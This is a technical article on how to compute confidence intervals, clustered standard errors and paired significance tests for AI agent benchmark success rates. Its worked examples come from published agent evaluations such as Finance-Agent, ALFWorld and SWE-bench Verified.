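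An agent that solves about half of 11 tasks could have a true success rate anywhere from just over a quarter to more than three-quarters. With 500 tasks, the range is still nearly nine percentage points wide.

The intervals are narrower near 10% and 90% than near 50%, because results vary less when an agent nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds. Relative to the success rate itself, though, the intervals are widest when the rate is low. For 4 successes out of 35, the upper limit is more than five times the lower one.

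At an observed rate of exactly 50%, the Wilson half-width simplifies to

half-width = 0.98/√(*n* + 3.84)

This comes to about 25 percentage points for 11 tasks, 16 for 35 tasks, 11 for 82 tasks, 8 for 134 tasks, 7 for 203 tasks and 4 for 500 tasks.

Because of the square root, halving the width takes about four times as many tasks. Suppose an agent solves half of all tasks. In a test of 35 tasks, the number it solves typically varies by about 3. In a test of 140, the number varies by about 6, only twice as much, because good and bad luck on individual tasks partly cancel out. Dividing by the number of tasks, the typical error in the success rate falls from 8.5 percentage points to 4.2.

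Narrowing the interval therefore requires many more tasks. At a success rate of 50%, a half-width of ten points requires 93 tasks, five points requires 381 and one point requires 9,601. Even testing an agent on all 537 Finance-Agent questions, public and private, would give a half-width of about four points.

### How often the intervals contain the true rate

Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on simulated results, where they knew the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 tests. They computed every type of interval for each test and measured each type's *coverage*, the share of its intervals that contained the true rate. They repeated the experiment five times with different random seeds, and the coverage hardly changed.

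A 95% interval should contain the true rate in 95% of tests, a share called its coverage. With 100 questions, the textbook interval's coverage was 92.5%, so it missed the true rate about once in 13 tests instead of once in 20. Its coverage was further from 95% in smaller tests. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to 95% coverage at all four test sizes.

The simulation favours the Bayesian method because it drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes, which guarantees correct average coverage. Wilson's good result is more informative, since that method makes no assumption about which true rates are common. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from narrower ranges, such as a cluster around 83%, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small tests but improved quickly with more questions.

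The 92.5% is also an average over all true rates, and it hides a large difference between them. The exact coverage with 100 tasks can be calculated for any particular rate:

| True success rate | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 94% |
| 95% | 88% | 97% |

The two methods do equally well when an agent solves about half of its tasks. When it solves 95%, the textbook interval misses the true rate more than twice as often as it should. Bowyer and colleagues call the textbook interval's performance "a fairly catastrophic failure", which is fair for 11 tasks but too strong for 100 tasks and a success rate near 50%.

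### When the textbook interval is good enough

Miller recommends the textbook method, which is to compute the standard error with the central limit theorem and take the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors as the interval. He also recommends printing the standard error in parentheses under each score. He says the method works for tests with "a large number of questions" and suggests that new tests have at least 1,000, a figure he derives from comparisons between two models.

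With 1,000 trials, the choice of method rarely matters. For 900 successes, the textbook interval is 88.1% to 91.9% and the Wilson interval is 88.0% to 91.7%. The difference can be small in agent benchmarks too. Without summaries, Spec-Cyc solved an average of 78 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks. For 78 successes, the textbook interval is 49.9% to 66.6% and the Wilson interval is 49.7% to 66.2%.

Even with many tasks, the textbook interval can be unreliable if nearly all the results are the same. An agent with a true success rate of 99% would pass all 203 TextCraft tasks of depth 2 about 13% of the time, and the textbook interval would then be 100% to 100%. An agent with a true rate of 99.9% would pass all of 1,000 tasks 37% of the time. A common rule of thumb is to use the textbook interval only when there are at least ten successes and ten failures. None of the four methods in the main Finance-Agent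 comparison meets this condition, since each solves only about four or five questions.

Miller's textbook method works for tests that give partial credit, such as two-thirds of a point for a spreadsheet solution that works on two of its three test files, as long as the standard error is calculated from the actual spread of the scores. The Wilson formula doesn't apply to these tests because it needs a count of successes and failures. Miller criticises the report on Meta's Llama 3 models for using the pass-or-fail formula on partial scores, which makes the intervals too wide. His method also extends easily to related tasks and to comparisons between agents.

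Bowyer and colleagues accept that the textbook interval is usually sufficient when its assumptions hold. But they argue that researchers can't easily tell in advance how many tasks it needs, and that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse in large tests. This argument is convincing for a single pass-or-fail success rate. The Wilson interval takes one line of code, and using it for every result removes the need to decide whether a test is large enough.

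### Why the bootstrap doesn't help

The *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results. For Finance-Agent, a program would draw 35 results at random from the 35 observed, returning each to the pool before drawing the next, and calculate their success rate. It would repeat this thousands of times and report the range containing the middle 95% of those rates.

Resampling makes the same substitution as the textbook method, even though it doesn't use the normal distribution directly. Each draw has a 5 in 35 chance of being a success, so the program simulates an agent whose true rate is the observed 14.3%. The interval is 2.9% to 25.7%, almost the same as the textbook 2.7% to 25.9%. If the agent failed every task, every resample would contain only failures, and the interval would again be 0% to 0%.

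More resampling adds no information about tasks outside the test. Bowyer and colleagues resampled each simulated test 10,000 times, and the bootstrap's coverage was still too low. Miller also advises against the bootstrap in ordinary cases, arguing that the textbook formula makes it unnecessary. He would keep it for complicated sampling schemes or estimates that have no simple formula.

### What "± 0.0" measures

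In many agent papers, the number after "±" isn't a confidence interval. Gharzeddine and Saab, for example, report the mean and standard deviation over three runs, and several of their standard deviations are zero. The next table compares some of these results with the Wilson interval for a single run.

| Agent | Held-out set | Reported result | Solved in each run | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
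| Spec-Cyc | Finance-Agent | 14.3 ± 0.0 | 5 of 35 | 6% to 29% |
| Gen-Cyc | TextCraft, depth 4 | 36.4 ± 0.0 | 4 of 11 | 15% to 65% |
| DepDAG without retries | TextCraft, depth 4 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0 of 11 | 0% to 26% |
| Gen-Cyc with gpt-5-mini | TextCraft, depth 4 | 100 ± 0.0 | 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% |
| Gen-Cyc with gpt-5-mini | TextCraft, depth 3 | 100 ± 0.0 | 82 of 82 | 96% to 100% |
| Gen-Cyc with gpt-5-mini | TextCraft, depth 2 | 100 ± 0.0 | 203 of 203 | 98% to 100% |

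The last three results look identical in the paper, but the evidence for them differs greatly in strength. An agent that solves only 80% of four-level recipes would still pass all 11 about 9% of the time, but it would have practically no chance of passing 203 tasks in a row.

A standard deviation of zero means the agent solved the same number of tasks in every run, though not necessarily the same tasks. The standard deviation across runs doesn't include the uncertainty from testing only those tasks, which is usually much larger. For example, ReAct scored 33.8 ± 0.4 on ALFWorld's 134 tasks, but the Wilson interval for a run with 45 successes is 26% to 42%, or about eight points either way.

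Gharzeddine and Saab warn that small differences on Finance-Agent may be due to chance. In their appendix, they give the Wilson formula and apply it to extra tests with two other models. But a reader who sees only the main table could easily mistake "14.3 ± 0.0" for a very precise result.

### Reporting results from a few tasks

In August 2025, METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reported that an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a success rate of 38% ("±19%, 95% CI") on 18 real software tasks, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and three from the Python testing tool hypothesis. This is a good way to report a result from so few tasks, because readers can see that the true rate might be 19% or 57%, and that the number after "±" describes a confidence interval rather than a standard deviation.

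For a 38% success rate on 18 tasks with one attempt each, the textbook formula gives a confidence interval of plus or minus 22 percentage points. METR's interval is slightly narrower, probably because the agent attempted each task several times. For 7 successes out of 18, or 39%, the Wilson interval is 20% to 61%.

It also helps to say what the attempts were. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests a system of language-model agents that writes programs for training robots. The system made ten independent attempts at each of five robot tasks, and an appendix gives the Wilson intervals. It produced a working controller in all ten attempts at balancing a pole on a cart (72% to 100%) and in four of the ten attempts at making a humanoid robot walk (17% to 69%). Each interval describes the system's reliability on that one task, not on robot tasks in general.

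A correction in METR's report shows how the textbook interval can mislead. METR staff checked 15 of the agent's submissions by hand and found none good enough to add to the project without further work. The original chart gave this result a confidence interval of [0, 0], which METR later acknowledged was incorrect. The Wilson interval for 0 of 15 is 0% to 20%, so the result is compatible with an agent that produces work usable without changes one time in five.

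## Repeated runs and related tasks

The Wilson interval for 5 successes in 35 tasks assumes that the agent attempted each task once and that the tasks are unrelated. Researchers often run the held-out set several times, which breaks the first assumption. Many benchmarks break the second because they contain several tasks from the same template, room or software project. In both cases, the episodes form *clusters*, groups that tend to succeed or fail together, so the number of episodes overstates how much information they provide.

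### What more runs can reduce

Suppose an agent has its own chance of success, *x*, on each task, perhaps 90% on one and 20% on another. If it attempts one randomly chosen task once, the variance of the result has two parts:

variance of one result = Var(*x*) + E[*x*(1 − *x*)]

The first part is the variance between tasks, which comes from some tasks being harder than others. The second is the variance within tasks, the luck that remains once the task is known. (E means the average over tasks.)

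Now suppose the agent attempts each of *n* tasks *K* times. A hard task is still hard on the tenth attempt, so the first part stays the same. The luck in separate attempts partly cancels out, which divides the second part by *K*:

variance of the success rate = ( Var(*x*) + E[*x*(1 − *x*)]/*K* ) / *n*

Miller works through an example in which each task's chance of success, *x*, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of *x* is then 1/2 and the average of *x*² is 1/3, so the variance between tasks is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 and the variance within tasks is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, or two-thirds of the total. Running each task twice halves the variance within tasks, which cuts the total by a third. Four runs cut the total by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

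For a held-out set of 35 tasks, the example gives these standard errors:

| Runs per task | Episodes | Standard error for similar tasks | Standard error for these 35 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 8.5 points | 6.9 points |
| 2 | 70 | 6.9 points | 4.9 points |
| 4 | 140 | 6.0 points | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 350 | 5.3 points | 2.2 points |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 4.9 points | 0 points |

The third column is for generalised accuracy and the last is for benchmark accuracy, which has no variance between tasks because the tasks are fixed. More runs can make the estimate of benchmark accuracy as precise as needed, but they soon stop improving the estimate of generalised accuracy.

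When more tasks are available, running new ones adds more precision per episode than repeating old ones. Running 70 tasks once gives a standard error of 6.0 points for the success rate on similar tasks, the same as running 35 tasks four times, with half the episodes. Repeated runs make most sense when the benchmark has no more tasks, as with TextCraft's 11 recipes of depth 4.

How much a second run helps depends on how consistent the agent is. If it always solves the same tasks and always fails the others, repeated runs add no information. Miller advises choosing *K*, the number of runs per task, so that the variance within tasks divided by *K* is much smaller than the variance between tasks. This requires estimating both variances.

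Three runs give a very poor estimate of the variance within tasks. The standard deviation between runs reflects only luck within tasks, so squaring it and multiplying by the number of tasks gives that variance. On ALFWorld, Gharzeddine and Saab report a standard deviation of 0.4 points for ReAct, which would make luck within tasks about 1% of the total variance. For Spec-Cyc they report 4.6 points, slightly more than the 4.3 expected if all 134 games were equally hard and luck explained all the variance. Some of the difference between ReAct and Spec-Cyc may be real, because Spec-Cyc's planner ran at temperature 1 and ReAct has no planner. But with three runs, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the usual estimate to six times it.

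Their published standard deviations are also about 18% smaller than the usual estimate, because they divided by the number of runs instead of by one less than that, which is normal for a sample. For example, ReAct's 3, 5 and 7 successes on the 11 deepest TextCraft recipes have a standard deviation of 14.8 points by their method and 18.2 by the usual one.

### Ten runs on 500 software bugs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks much more thoroughly. They tested all 12 combinations of three language models, two control programs and two temperature settings, running each ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 episodes in total. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A researcher who ran the agent only once, as most do, could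 have published any score in that range.

The model DeepSWE-preview with the control program R2E-Gym averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The variance within tasks is therefore about 0.11, half of the total of 0.23. A single run has a standard error of 1.5 points when estimating the success rate on these 500 bugs, and 2.1 points when estimating the rate on similar bugs. Averaging ten runs reduces the error for these bugs to 0.5 points, but the error for similar bugs only to 1.6.

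The repeated attempts also show how much the tasks differ in difficulty. Over five attempts, this agent solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once and 15.5% every time. If it had the same 34.4% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would have solved 88% at least once and only 0.5% every time.

Runs still differed at temperature 0, where Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym scored between 19.8% and 25.2%. Rounding varies slightly with the hardware and with how a server groups its requests, which can change the model's next word. The agent then acts on that word and reads the result, so the difference grows. In two runs of one Django task, the agent wrote the same first 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then proposed to "search" for a piece of code in one run and to "check" the source in the other. It looked in a single file in the first run and put its patch in the wrong place, while in the second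 it searched a whole directory and fixed the bug.

Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average from 31.4% to 20.4% with the other control program. The setting changed the agent's ability without making its results repeatable, which is a good reason to follow Miller's advice not to change the temperature.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. These figures account only for random variation between runs on the same task, so they apply only to these 500 bugs.

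Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times on a single task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. On the study's accuracy measure, results from the same pairing typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. This many runs measure performance on the one task well, but the improved programs kept only a third of their gain when the task changed slightly, to flights from a later year.

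### Counting episodes as tasks

The most common mistake with repeated runs is to use the number of episodes in a formula that requires the number of tasks. In an extra test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gharzeddine and Saab had ReAct answer the 35 held-out Finance-Agent questions twice. It succeeded in 16 of the 70 episodes, which they report as a 22.9% success rate with a Wilson interval of 14.6% to 34.0%. That interval would be correct if the 70 episodes came from 70 unrelated questions.

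If the second run had repeated every outcome of the first, it would have added no information, and the right interval would be the one for 8 successes in 35, 12.1% to 39.0%. The right width is between that and the width for fully independent attempts, depending on how strongly the outcomes of the two attempts at each question are correlated.

The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures this agreement. It is 0 if two results from the same cluster are no more alike than any other two, and 1 if they are always the same. For repeated runs, ρ is the share of the total variance that is between tasks, which is 1/3 in Miller's example.

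Suppose each cluster has *m* results, each with variance *v*. If they were independent, their sum would have variance *mv*. Correlation adds ρ*v* for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of results, for a total of *mv*[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]. The factor by which clustering has increased the variance is the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of episodes by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent results that would be equally informative.

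Gharzeddine and Saab's comparison of ReAct with Gen-Cyc contains enough detail to estimate ρ. ReAct's 16 successes covered ten different questions, so it solved six questions twice and four once. If the two attempts at each question were independent, a success rate of 22.9% would produce one success and one failure on about 35% of the questions, or 12.3 of the 35. This happened on only four, so ρ is about 1 − 4/12.3 = 0.68.

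| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 70 | 14.6% to 34.0% |
| 0.68 | 1.68 | 42 | 12.7% to 37.6% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 35 | 12.1% to 39.0% |

The second run therefore added about as much information as seven new questions, instead of 35. The middle interval is approximate because the estimate of ρ comes from few questions and the Wilson formula assumes independent results. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls this use of the effective sample size a first-order heuristic and recommends modeling the correlation directly.

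The published interval is also wrong for benchmark accuracy, but in the other direction. If only these 35 questions matter, the uncertainty comes from chance variation between runs of the same question. To calculate the standard error, one estimates the variance of each question's average, adds these variances, takes the square root and divides by 35. The four questions with mixed results contribute 1/4 each and the others contribute nothing, so the standard error is 1/35, or 2.9 points, and the interval is roughly 17% to 28%.

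*Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) reports both kinds of uncertainty. The "rerun" standard error on its main score measures how much the score would vary if the same fixed evaluation were repeated, while the standard errors on its pass rates and costs are clustered by task. With only three repetitions per task, the paper uses the wider *t*-distribution for the rerun error and notes that the intervals still may not reach 95% coverage.

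Even a weak correlation between runs of the same task matters when there are many runs per task. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in an agent's memory, has 360 runs, ten on each of 36 facts. The correlation is only 0.077, but the design effect is 1.69, almost the same as for ReAct's two runs with a correlation of 0.68. Before correcting for this correlation, one effect in the study was 1.99 standard errors from zero, just enough to count as significant. After the correction, its confidence interval included zero.

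Other agents fall between these two cases or slightly above them. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of tasks for general-purpose assistants, and 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests finding and combining facts from several documents. With a correlation in GAIA's range, five runs of one task give as much information about similar tasks as single runs of 1.2 to 2.3 tasks.

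Mustahsan and colleagues also say that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the correlation rises too, but this isn't true in general. An agent that solves every task 95% of the time has a correlation of 0, because the tasks don't differ, yet it is clearly better than an agent that always solves the same half of the tasks, which has a correlation of 1. The correlation is useful for calculating uncertainty, but not for ranking agents.

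When a test samples several responses to each prompt, the number of flagged prompts doesn't show how many responses were bad. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses a published safety test that flagged 4 of 328 prompts. The developer had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. The share of prompts with a problem has an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive responses, though, and the developer didn't report how many of those were bad, so nobody can calculate their share.

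### Tasks that share a template, room or repository

Different tasks can also form clusters. AppWorld has three variants of each scenario, so its 168 normal test tasks come from 56 scenarios. If results within a scenario had a correlation of 0.5, the design effect would be 2 and the test would be as informative as 84 unrelated tasks. ALFWorld's 134 unseen games must share rooms, since the simulator has only 120 and most of ALFWorld's games are set in rooms that the unseen games don't use.

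The usual correction is the *clustered standard error*, which doesn't need a separate estimate of ρ or clusters of equal size:

clustered standard error = (1/*n*) √[ Σ_c ( Σ_i (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*) )² ]

*n* is the total number of results, *s*ᵢ is a single result and *s̄* is the overall success rate. The inner sum adds the differences between each result in cluster *c* and the overall success rate, and the outer sum adds the squares of those totals over all clusters. Positive and negative differences partly cancel before the squaring if results in a cluster are unrelated, but they accumulate and increase the standard error if the results rise and fall together.

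The formula also works for repeated runs, with each task as a cluster. For ReAct's 70 episodes, a question solved twice has a total deviation of 2 − 0.457 = 1.543, a question solved once has 0.543, and an unsolved one has −0.457. The squares of these deviations add up to 20.7 across all questions, so the standard error is √20.7 / 70, or 6.5 percentage points. Ignoring the clusters would give 5.0.

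Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on three question-and-answer tests, using real results from Anthropic's models. The ratio is the clustered standard error divided by the ordinary one.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ratio | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 reading passages | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems, each in ten languages | 1.88 | about 710 |
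| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 reading passages | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but is less informative about new material. Part of the reason is that DROP's clusters are larger, with about 16 questions per passage compared with three in RACE-H. Agent benchmarks could have higher or lower ratios, so researchers should measure the effect instead of using a number from this table.

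Some benchmarks have nested clusters. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether agents break European Union law, has 600 requests rewritten from 60 originals and runs each request ten times, for 6,000 episodes in total. The paper averages the ten trials of each request and then clusters the 600 averages by original. Clustering at the widest level is enough because it allows for any correlation within each group, including correlation between repeated trials.

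Whether to cluster at the widest level depends on whether the groups at that level are a sample from a larger collection. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software projects. If the claim concerns bugs in software generally, the 12 projects are a sample, and the standard error should treat them as clusters. If the claim concerns only bugs in those 12 projects, they are strata, and separating them makes the success rate more precise. For accuracy on the benchmark's own fixed tasks, the grouping by project doesn't matter, and the only uncertainty comes from random variation between attempts. That variation may be shared across tasks, for example if a server fault spoils a whole run.

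### When there are few clusters

With 12 projects, clustering can make a success rate much less precise. If results within a project had a correlation of just 0.1 and the projects were equally large, with about 42 tasks each, the 500 tasks would be as informative as 99 independent ones. Django in fact supplies nearly half of the 500 tasks, which would reduce the effective number to 40 or fewer.

The clustered standard error is also least reliable when there are few clusters, which is when it matters most. It uses the clusters in the test to estimate how much clusters vary, and a few clusters may be similar by chance. If all the tasks belonged to one cluster, their differences from the mean would sum to zero, and the formula would give a standard error of zero. Researchers can partly correct for this by multiplying the variance by *G*/(*G* − 1), where *G* is the number of clusters, and by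 using the *t*-distribution. These corrections help most when the clusters are of similar size.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated tests in which the success rate varied randomly from cluster to cluster. In small tests, intervals contained the true rate too rarely, whether they used the clustered standard error or ignored the clusters. Only intervals from a *hierarchical Bayesian model* had the right coverage at every test size.

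In this model, each cluster has its own success rate, and these rates follow a beta distribution around the overall rate. To estimate the overall rate and the spread together, Bowyer and colleagues draw thousands of possible pairs of values and calculate how likely the observed successes would be under each pair. They then resample the pairs in proportion to those likelihoods and take the middle 95% of the overall rates. With only a few clusters, a large spread remains plausible even if their results are similar, so the interval stays wide. If an agent fails every task, the interval still extends above zero.

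As in the simulations without clusters, the simulated data fit the Bayesian model's starting assumptions better than real results would. With four or five clusters, those assumptions can noticeably affect the result, so it's worth trying others and reporting how much the interval changes.

### Bootstraps and mixed models

A *task-level bootstrap* draws whole tasks at random, with replacement, and includes all the episodes of each task drawn. Resampling individual episodes would wrongly count each episode as a separate task. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) uses 1,000 task-level resamples to study how well models predict their own success on two sets of terminal tasks. Each task has up to 32 attempts, but the uncertainty correctly reflects the number of tasks, 89 in one set and 100 in the other.

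The bootstrap is convenient for quantities whose standard error has no simple formula, such as the gap between a model's predicted and actual success. It doesn't help with very small tests. When tasks are related, it should resample whole groups instead of single tasks. With four groups, it is no more trustworthy than a clustered standard error.

Keller and colleagues recommend *mixed models*, which use the results of several agents at once. In a simple version, the logarithm of the odds of success is the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty, and the difficulties follow a normal distribution. When 22 language models answer the same questions, researchers can see which questions are hard, which helps them separate difficulty from luck. They can also add a term for each room or repository to account for related tasks.

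A mixed model can narrow the interval for generalised accuracy and also show where repeated runs would help. In an example from NIST, a group of language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two kinds of reasoning problem, one about tables of data and one about whether an argument is logically valid. Although the averages don't show it, the models' results were more consistent on each table question than on each logic problem, while the table questions differed more from one another. Extra runs would therefore be more useful for the logic problems, and extra questions for the tables.

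### Which method to use

| Situation | Method |
|---|---|
| One run of unrelated tasks | Wilson interval |
| Several runs, and only these tasks matter | Standard error from the variance within each task |
| Several runs, and similar tasks matter | Standard error of the tasks' average results, if there are at least 40 or so tasks and success isn't close to 0% or 100% |
| Related tasks in 40 or more groups | Clustered standard error, by group |
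| Few tasks or groups, or success near 0% or 100% | Hierarchical Bayesian model |
| A complicated measure on about 100 tasks or more | Task-level bootstrap |
| Several agents with results for every task | Mixed model |

The figure of 40 is a rule of thumb, and more are needed when the groups are very uneven. All these methods except the Wilson interval require the results of each task, which papers seldom publish. A table listing each task's group, number of successes and number of attempts would let readers apply whichever method suits their question.

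Without those results, a reader can calculate a cautious interval for unrelated tasks from the average success rate, using the number of tasks as the sample size. Spec-Cyc's three Finance-Agent runs produced 15 successes in 105 episodes. A sample size of 105 episodes gives an interval of 9% to 22%, and a sample size of 35 questions gives 6% to 29%. The episode-based interval is almost certainly too narrow for new questions, though the question-based one may be somewhat too wide.

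## Comparing two agents and planning the number of tasks

Most papers report success rates to show that one agent is better than another. A common check is to compute a confidence interval for each rate and see whether the two intervals overlap. The difference is probably real if they don't, but it may still be real if they do. With small held-out sets, the intervals are so wide that they usually overlap.

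Suppose agent A solves 13 of 35 tasks and agent B solves 7, all of which A also solves. Their Wilson intervals, 23% to 54% and 10% to 36%, overlap considerably. But their results differ on six tasks, and A solves all six. If the agents were equally good, the chance of one of them solving all six would be only about 3%.

Checking whether two agents' 95% confidence intervals overlap is too strict a test, even when the agents face different tasks. Two intervals of equal width separate only when the gap between the success rates exceeds 3.9 standard errors of one rate. The standard error of the difference is √2 times that of one rate, so a gap of 2.8 standard errors of one rate is enough for significance at the 5% level.

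Comparing the agents' separate intervals is an even stricter check when both agents face the same tasks. If a held-out set happens to contain unusually hard tasks, both success rates fall, but the gap between them changes little. Each interval allows for this variation in difficulty, although most of it cancels out in the comparison.

### The paired difference and the exact test

A *paired comparison* looks at the agents task by task. Each task scores +1 if only A solves it, −1 if only B solves it and 0 if they do equally well. If *b* is the number of tasks that only A solves, *c* the number that only B solves and *n* the total, then:

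gap = (*b* − *c*)/*n*

standard error = (1/*n*) √[ *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n* ]

Miller gives a general version for partial credit, which uses the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences divided by √*n*.

Here is a case with 35 tasks, of which A solves ten and B solves seven.

| | B solves it | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves it | 5 | 5 |
| A fails | 2 | 23 |

The gap is 3/35, or 8.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 7.4 points. Treating the two rates as independent would give a standard error of 10.2 points. The paired 95% interval runs from about −6 to 23 points, so A could be slightly worse than B or much better.

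With so few differences, an exact test is safer than the normal approximation. The *sign test*, also called the exact McNemar test for pass-or-fail results, uses only the seven tasks on which the agents differ. If the agents were equally good, each of those tasks would be as likely to favour one as the other, like seven tosses of a fair coin. Of the 128 possible sequences, 29 have at least five heads and another 29 have at least five tails. The *p-value*, the chance of a split at least as uneven as five to two if the agents were equally good, is therefore 58/128, or 0.45. Researchers usually call a difference significant if *p* is below 0.05. In Python, `binomtest(5, 7).pvalue` calculates the *p*-value.

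The normal approximation would give a *p*-value of about 0.25 here. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows that the sign test, the bootstrap and the paired standard error give nearly the same answer when the two agents' results differ on many tasks, but seven such tasks are too few for that.

If the agents differ on five tasks and A wins all of them, *p* = 0.0625. With six tasks, *p* = 0.031, so a result can be significant only if the agents differ on at least six tasks. If B wins any tasks, A needs a larger lead, as the next table shows.

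| Tasks only B solves | Tasks only A must solve | Gap on 11 tasks | Gap on 35 tasks | Gap on 134 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 55 points | 17 points | 4.5 points |
| 1 | 8 | 64 points | 20 points | 5.2 points |
| 2 | 10 | impossible | 23 points | 6.0 points |
| 5 | 15 | impossible | 29 points | 7.5 points |
| 10 | 23 | impossible | 37 points | 9.7 points |

One agent could solve five more of TextCraft's 11 deepest recipes than another, a lead of 45 percentage points, and the difference still wouldn't be statistically significant.

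### What the published averages can settle

On Finance-Agent, ReAct averaged 12.4% and Gen-Cyc averaged 15.2%, the highest success rate of the four methods. Over three runs of 35 questions, ReAct had 13 successes and Gen-Cyc had 16, a difference of an average of one question per run. When one agent leads by a single task, the sign test always gives *p* = 1, regardless of how many tasks the agents differ on. Gharzeddine and Saab rightly call the Finance-Agent differences "contrastive rather than conclusive".

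On ALFWorld, by contrast, ReAct averaged 33.8% and Spec-Cyc 58.2%, or about 45 and 78 of the 134 games. The paper doesn't report which games each method solved, so the exact *p*-value is unknown, but the totals limit it to about 0.004 or less. It would be about 0.004 if the two methods never solved the same game, so that Spec-Cyc alone solved 78 and ReAct alone solved 45. It would be smallest if Spec-Cyc solved every game that ReAct solved, because all 33 differences would then favour Spec-Cyc.

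The same reasoning applies to the other comparisons. The next table treats each method's average as the result of one run.

| Comparison | Tasks solved | *p* with most overlap | *p* with least overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent: Gen-Cyc and ReAct | 5 and 4 of 35 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| ALFWorld: Spec-Cyc and Gen-Cyc | 78 and 76 of 134 | 0.5 | 0.93 |
| ALFWorld: DepDAG and ReAct | 59 and 45 of 134 | 0.0001 | 0.20 |
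| ALFWorld: Spec-Cyc and ReAct | 78 and 45 of 134 | below 0.000001 | 0.004 |

Only the comparison of DepDAG with ReAct requires results for each task to settle. DepDAG's lead of 14 games is significant if ReAct solved at most 15 games that DepDAG didn't, and not otherwise. Publishing *b* and *c* for each pair of methods would resolve this. Miller also suggests publishing the correlation between two agents' scores, which lets readers calculate the paired standard error.

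Gharzeddine and Saab do report such counts for their extra Finance-Agent test with Gemini 2.5 Pro. After they combined the repeated attempts at each question, ReAct and Gen-Cyc solved seven of the same questions, ReAct alone solved three others, and Gen-Cyc alone solved one. A split of 3 to 1 gives *p* = 0.63.

When only the two success rates are available, Bowyer and colleagues suggest a Bayesian comparison. It draws thousands of plausible true rates for each agent from its beta posterior and subtracts one agent's rates from the other's. With 5 successes out of 35 for Gen-Cyc and 4 for ReAct, the interval for Gen-Cyc's lead runs from about −13 to 19 percentage points, and the probability that Gen-Cyc is better is about 63%. This method ignores the pairing of results by task, so the interval is usually wider than necessary. Their paired version estimates the correlation between the agents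 from the task results. In their simulations of small tests, its intervals had close to the right coverage, while those from the normal approximation were too narrow.

The sign test assumes that tasks are unrelated, but many ALFWorld games share rooms, so the p-value of 0.004 is probably too low. With enough rooms, we can correct for this by applying the clustered standard error used for single success rates to the task-by-task differences.

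A paired test on one version of each agent also doesn't show that one *method* of building agents is better. Gen-Cyc uses a single graph for the whole benchmark, so a different graph from its planner could change the success rate on every task at once. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes an early warning about this problem. Reimers and Gurevych (2018) compared single scores from identical systems and found apparently significant differences in up to 26% of comparisons. Comparing methods requires building several agents with each one.

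### How noisy paired comparisons usually are

The standard error of a paired difference depends on how often the two agents disagree, which researchers don't know before the test. Wang measured this standard error for more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that, as a rule of thumb, it is about the same as the standard error of one model's success rate. If the two models' results were independent, it would be √2 times as large.

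A simple model explains the rule. Suppose both agents have the same chance *u* of solving a given task, and *u* is close to 0 or 1 for most tasks. Two independent attempts at the task have different outcomes with probability 2*u*(1 − *u*). If *u* follows a beta distribution with parameters *p* and 1 − *p*, where *p* is the overall success rate, this probability averages *p*(1 − *p*), which is the variance of a single result.

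Wang uses HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems, as a worked example. For models that solve about half of the problems, the observed gap between two models must reach the following size to give a *p*-value below 0.05.

| Analysis | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaging many answers per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
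| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaging many answers per problem | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

Pairing the two agents' results by task requires no extra model calls, because it uses the same answers. Averaging several attempts at each task requires more calls, and it helps a comparison more than it helps a single success rate. Similar models do poorly on the same tasks, so pairing removes much of the variance between tasks. The remaining variance comes mostly from luck in individual attempts, which averaging reduces.

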